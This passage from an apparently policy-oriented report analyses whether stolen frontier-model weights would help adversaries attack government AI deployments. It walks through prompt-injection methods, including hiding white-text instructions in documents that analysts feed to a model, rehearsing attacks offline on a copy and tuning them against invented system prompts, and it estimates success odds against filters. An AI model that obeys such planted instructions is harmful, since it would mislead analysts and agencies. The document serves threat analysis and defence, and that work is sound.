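The lack of a confirmed theft is only modest evidence that none has happened. SecurityWeek points out that an intruder can copy weights without altering the original file, so the owner may never notice. A lab that did notice might keep quiet. KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, reported in July 2026 that no mandatory public disclosure rule covers AI labs' failures to contain their models. Listed companies such as Microsoft must tell investors about hacks that matter to the business, but they decide which hacks qualify.

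RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and concluded that nobody could yet protect an internet-connected model from the most capable attackers. It thought the necessary measures might take about five years to put in place, until around 2029.

### Copying a model through its public interface

American officials have accused Chinese companies of distillation, which is often reported as theft but doesn't involve taking the weights. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026), the agencies said these companies had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok since 2024, allegedly spreading their requests over many accounts,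 cloud providers and resellers to avoid notice. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* adds that Moonshot allegedly distilled 18 American models, including Fable 5, to train its Kimi models.

Even if all of this is true, it wouldn't give any of these companies Claude's weights. Each would have its own model that imitates some of Claude's answers. A thief with the weights could compute the exact probability that Claude will obey a planted instruction, but a company couldn't do that with its imitation.

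Experiments by Angell and colleagues suggest that distillation may still help an attacker a little. But a company that distils a model has to get millions of answers past the vendor's monitoring, which a thief avoids by copying a single file.

Distillation and weight theft also need different remedies. The agencies advised AI developers to detect distillation, change how their models respond to it and share intelligence with each other. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued that better detection could leave companies that depend on distillation struggling to keep up, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). These measures would not affect someone who already had the weights.

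### What a thief would and wouldn't have

To use stolen weights, a thief needs only computing power and a description of how the model's layers fit together. RAND notes that the thief might work this out from the weights. The thief could then fine-tune the model to remove its refusals. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that an adversary could strip the safeguards and redistribute the unconstrained model at scale.

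Most public warnings concern misuse of the stolen models themselves, rather than attacks on the government's own AI. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority*, for example, argues that stolen models could strengthen China's military and its hacking of American infrastructure. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* comes closer to addressing attacks on government AI. It lists "targeted attacks" among the possible results when someone steals or alters weights, but doesn't describe how such an attack would work.

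A thief who had only the public weights would lack most of what makes up a government deployment:

| What the thief lacks | Why the weights don't supply it | How the thief might make up for it |
|---|---|---|
| Agency data and prompts | They are in the agency's own accounts and storage | Break into the agency, or trick its model into revealing them |
| System prompts | The operator adds them each time the model runs | Guess them and test attacks against many guesses |
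| External filters | They are separate software, often with weights of their own | Study a filter that the vendor also sells publicly |
| Credentials | Passwords and API keys are on other systems | Phish employees or buy stolen keys |
| Fine-tuning data of a customised model | The vendor added it after copying the public model | Steal the customised weights as well |

Stolen credentials can be more useful than stolen weights because they give access to the live deployment, which weights alone do not. An intruder with an agency employee's login could see whatever that employee can see. Google's security researchers have described "LLMjacking", in which criminals take over an organisation's paid access to AI models. Greig reports that some victims incurred more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a day.

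The last row of the table shows why stealing Claude Gov itself would be different from, and probably worse than, stealing commercial Claude. Everforth ECS's *Securing Sensitive AI*, a contractor's blog post, argues that a model trained on sensitive data inherits the data's classification, since someone with the weights might reconstruct parts of the data. Someone with only the public weights can't recover anything that the vendor taught only to the customised version.

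### The agency runs the stolen weights or a close derivative

Vendors replace their models often, so a stolen copy may soon be a version that agencies no longer use. The thief may also have taken a model that agencies never used. The Cipher Brief expects unreleased models to become attractive targets as China catches up with the public ones, and a stolen unreleased model would match a government deployment only if the vendor later sold it to agencies.

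AWS, Google and Microsoft publish the names of the models in their government clouds, so attackers can easily see which versions agencies can use and choose which weights to steal. An attacker who stays inside a vendor's network can also copy the next version when it arrives.

This premise is very likely true for the unclassified editions of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini. It is much less certain for Claude Gov, whose parent model is undisclosed. A thief with several generations of Claude would be more likely to have that model than a thief with one.

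### The weights reveal weaknesses that ordinary users couldn't find

If an agency runs the commercial model unchanged, its adversaries can practise attacks on the public version with an ordinary subscription, without stealing the weights. For example, they can hide an instruction in a document, ask the public product to summarise the document, and see whether the model follows the instruction. In the prompt injection contest that Dziemian and colleagues reported, participants fooled all 13 models without access to the weights.

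However, the vendor can see customers practising attacks and may close their accounts if it notices a suspicious pattern. PromptRiskDB's *Full AI Model Access*, which reproduces an entry from MITRE's ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI, describes how an adversary with a copied model can prepare and check attacks offline, where they are hard to detect. RAND also estimated in 2024 that running a stolen model would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, so a million attempts of a thousand tokens each would cost under $5,000.

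The best-known sceptical study, RAND's *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022), concerns a different kind of AI. It examined ways of hiding objects from the American military's image-recognition systems and found many of them infeasible, both because the attacker would need to know too much and because the attacks were impractical to deliver. A theft would remove much of the first obstacle but would not make delivery easier. Many of the experiments assumed full access to the model, which RAND called a best-case scenario for the attacker.

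SecurityWeek illustrates the danger with the example of criminals who steal a bank's fraud-detection model and use it to learn which transactions it misses. The comparison is imperfect because the fraud model is itself the bank's defence, while an agency's chatbot is usually a tool protected by other defences.

Nobody has published an attack developed on a stolen frontier model, so the size of the thief's advantage is unknown. It is probably largest for the models that are hardest to fool by hand, such as Claude Opus 4.5 in the contest, because attacks on them have the most room to improve with access to the weights.

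### The weaknesses survive in the deployed version

Even identical weights can behave differently in an agency's deployment, because the model is given a system prompt, documents and tools that the thief has never seen. For example, an instruction to email a file to an outsider won't work if the agency's model can't send email.

A thief can prepare for an unknown system prompt by testing each attack against hundreds of invented ones and keeping the attacks that work with most of them. Tan and colleagues' results on open models suggest this could be enough. PromptRiskDB's *Transferable adversarial attacks from open to closed-source models* reports that some attacks developed on open models also work on closed ones despite the provider's defences.

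The model's tendency to follow planted instructions probably carries over from the stolen copy to an unchanged government edition, and at least partly to a lightly fine-tuned one. Whether the agency's model can act on those instructions depends on its tools, which the thief can only guess.

### The attacker can get text to the model

Getting text to an unclassified edition is often easy, because much of an agency's work is reading what outsiders send. Companies bid for contracts, citizens comment on proposed rules, and applicants attach letters to their claims. An attacker can submit a similar document and wait for an employee to ask a model to summarize it.

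Classified networks seem to be out of reach. Isolation keeps out connections, though, and planted text doesn't need one if the government carries it in. Consider a hypothetical case:

1. A foreign intelligence service expects American forces to capture its laptops or intercept its email.
2. It hides a sentence in some ordinary documents, perhaps in white letters on a white page, telling any AI model to describe a certain missile unit as inactive.
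3. The Americans obtain the documents and move them onto a classified network through an approved transfer.
4. An analyst asks the model to summarise several hundred documents, and the model processes the hidden sentence along with the rest.

Planting false papers to deceive an enemy is an old idea. In 1943 British intelligence put false invasion plans on a corpse and left it for the Germans to find. Now an adversary could write the text for an AI model and test it on a copy of that model first.

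The plan would often fail. The foreign service wouldn't know whether the Americans had obtained the document, whether anyone had given it to a model, or which model that was. Software that extracts or translates the text might drop or reword the hidden sentence, which could spoil a carefully tuned attack. An analyst who found the sentence would learn that the foreign service expected the Americans to get the document, and might stop trusting everything else from the same source.

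Isolation also limits the damage. A hijacked model can't send secrets to a foreign server if its network has no route there, so the likely harm is a false or incomplete summary. That could still be serious. Small Wars Journal (2026) warns that AI is entering intelligence analysis and command support much faster than the security frameworks meant to protect it are developing, and that manipulating a system's outputs may be enough to cause severe disruption.

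The objection about isolated networks is therefore partly right. An attacker can't reach Claude Gov at will or see the result of an attack, but intelligence agencies deliberately collect hostile documents, so text planted in them can reach the model.

### The surrounding defences don't stop the attack

An agency can put filters around its model, restrict the tools it may use and have people check its work. None of these safeguards is in the stolen file, so the thief can't test attacks against the exact combination the agency uses.

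A broader reason for doubt is that an organisation capable of stealing weights from a frontier lab could probably get into many agencies by ordinary means. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) observes that conventional cyberattacks on AI systems are often more practical than mathematically designed inputs when the attacker already has network access, and that such inputs may fail in real conditions.

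This is a good argument against stealing weights *in order to* attack an agency. It is weaker if the thief wanted the model for its abilities, because they then already have the weights and can rehearse an attack with little extra effort. It is weaker still for a classified network, where a foreign service may find it easier to get a document onto the network than to gain access to it.

The defences are also uneven. Model Armor is missing at IL4, and Claude Gov's monitor only records. Human checking helps most when people read the original documents, so an agency that uses a model because nobody has time to read them loses much of that protection.

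*Mind the Gap* (2024) makes the related argument that the policy debate has concentrated too much on computing thresholds and on limiting the release of model weights. An agency that relied on its vendor to keep the weights secret would likewise overlook attacks through planted text, which can work without a theft.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a thief develops a prompt injection that succeeds 60 per cent of the time on the stolen copy. On an agency's fine-tuned version it keeps 70 per cent of that success rate, and the agency's filter lets it through 20 per cent of the time. The chance that a single attempt succeeds is

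s = 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.084, or 8.4 per cent

If the thief makes 20 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.084)²⁰ ≈ 0.83, or 83 per cent

The second result depends heavily on the attempts being independent. A filter that blocks one hidden instruction will probably block a near copy of it. In the extreme case, there is a 20 per cent chance that the filter always passes this type of attack and an 80 per cent chance that it never does. More attempts then help only if the filter passes this type of attack, so the chance of success never rises above 20 per cent. The same can happen if fine-tuning either removes a weakness completely or leaves it untouched.

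Defenders can also react. Suppose the attempts are independent, and staff investigate one blocked attempt in ten and then shut the attacker out. Each attempt then has an 8.4 per cent chance of success and an 8 per cent chance of discovery, so the thief succeeds before being discovered about half the time.

| Assumption | One attempt | Twenty attempts |
|---|---|---|
| All attempts are independent | 8.4% | 83% |
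| Staff investigate one blocked attempt in ten and shut the attacker out | 8.4% | 50% |
| The filter always passes this type of attack or never does | 8.4% | 20% |
| As above, and the weakness survives fine-tuning completely or not at all | 8.4% | 14% |
| Independent attempts without a theft, at 20% success on the public model instead of 60% | 2.8% | 43% |

In the last row, the theft accounts for only part of the risk. It triples the chance that a single attempt succeeds but doesn't quite double the chance that at least one of 20 does, because repeated attempts make up for some of the missing skill.

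A patient attacker can make attempts more independent by using 20 different types of attack instead of 20 versions of one. Stolen weights make this easier because the thief can develop each type in private.

### Verdicts by type of edition

| Type of edition | Does a theft of the public weights carry over? | Main remaining obstacle for the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Unclassified, model unchanged (such as Claude for Government) | Yes, almost completely | The agency's filters and limits on the model's tools |
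| Unclassified, safeguards altered (such as Gemini at IL4 without Model Armor) | Yes, and the danger grows if the agency has fewer filters | Whatever filters and limits remain |
| Fine-tuned on a classified network (Claude Gov) | Partly, if the thief has the right parent model | Getting text in, with no way to see the result |

When an unclassified edition runs the commercial model unchanged, the thief has the exact weights the agency uses and can often send the agency documents. But the theft helps least in this case, because the attacker could have practised on the public product. Stolen weights help more if the vendor monitors its public service closely or if the model is very hard to fool with handwritten attacks.

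Altering a model's safeguards changes the odds that an attack succeeds but leaves the weights the same. It can also make a successful attack worse, as with a hijacked Mythos 5.2 in GovCloud. ChatGPT Mil belongs in this category only if OpenAI didn't change the weights when customising it.

An attack on Claude Gov needs several uncertain steps to go right in a row, so any particular attempt will probably fail. But a successful attack would be hard to notice from outside, since Anthropic can't see how anyone uses the deployed model. Some commercial models run unaltered on classified networks. If Microsoft's classified GPT-5.2 has the public weights, a thief with those weights could rehearse on an exact copy, but getting text to the classified model would be as hard as it is with Claude Gov.

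### Measures that would break the argument

| Measure | Premise it weakens | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the model with one from a new training run | The agency runs the stolen weights or a derivative | Someone has to know or suspect that a theft has happened |
| Train the model further to resist attacks | The weaknesses survive | In tests on open models, further training reduced transfer without ending it |
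| Rewrite or clean up documents before the model processes them | The weaknesses survive | A plainly worded instruction may survive the rewriting |
| Keep untrusted documents away from the model | The attacker can get text to it | Some agencies exist to read such documents |
| Use filters that the vendor doesn't sell or describe publicly | The defences fail | Repeated attempts may reveal what they block |
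| Limit what the model may do without a person's approval | The defences fail | The model saves its users less work |

Replacing the model is the most complete remedy if the new version comes from a separate training run. If the vendor only fine-tunes the compromised model a little further, the stolen weights will still closely resemble the new ones. Replacing the model regularly and often would help even with undetected thefts, as long as the thief no longer has access to the vendor's servers.

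Limits on the model's actions work even if nobody detects the theft or the attack. If a model can read public comments but can't open personnel files or send messages, text planted in a comment can't make it leak those files. At worst, the text can make the model write a misleading summary. An agency could have a second, unrelated model summarise the same documents and compare the results. PromptRiskDB lists using several models together among MITRE's countermeasures, because it is harder to design an input that fools them all. A thief with one company's weights would have to fool another company's model without being able to study its weights.

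Undisclosed filters are more useful after a theft than before one, because they are the part of the system the thief still can't copy. An agency would gain the most by changing its filters from time to time, so that what an attacker learned from failed attempts goes out of date.

Vendors can also make the weights harder to steal. RAND recommends keeping them on a small number of closely monitored systems and letting fewer people reach them. Selling the same model through several government and commercial clouds makes this more difficult, since each host adds copies to guard. RAND also suggests physically limiting how fast data can leave the machines that store weights. If a connection could carry only one megabyte a second, a one-terabyte model would take more than 11 days to copy, which would give the owner time to notice.

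*AI Security Priorities* proposes hardware that protects weights more strongly than today's confidential computing, and suggests that it could allow AI to be used in highly sensitive national security settings. The same kind of hardware would have to protect the commercial copies too.
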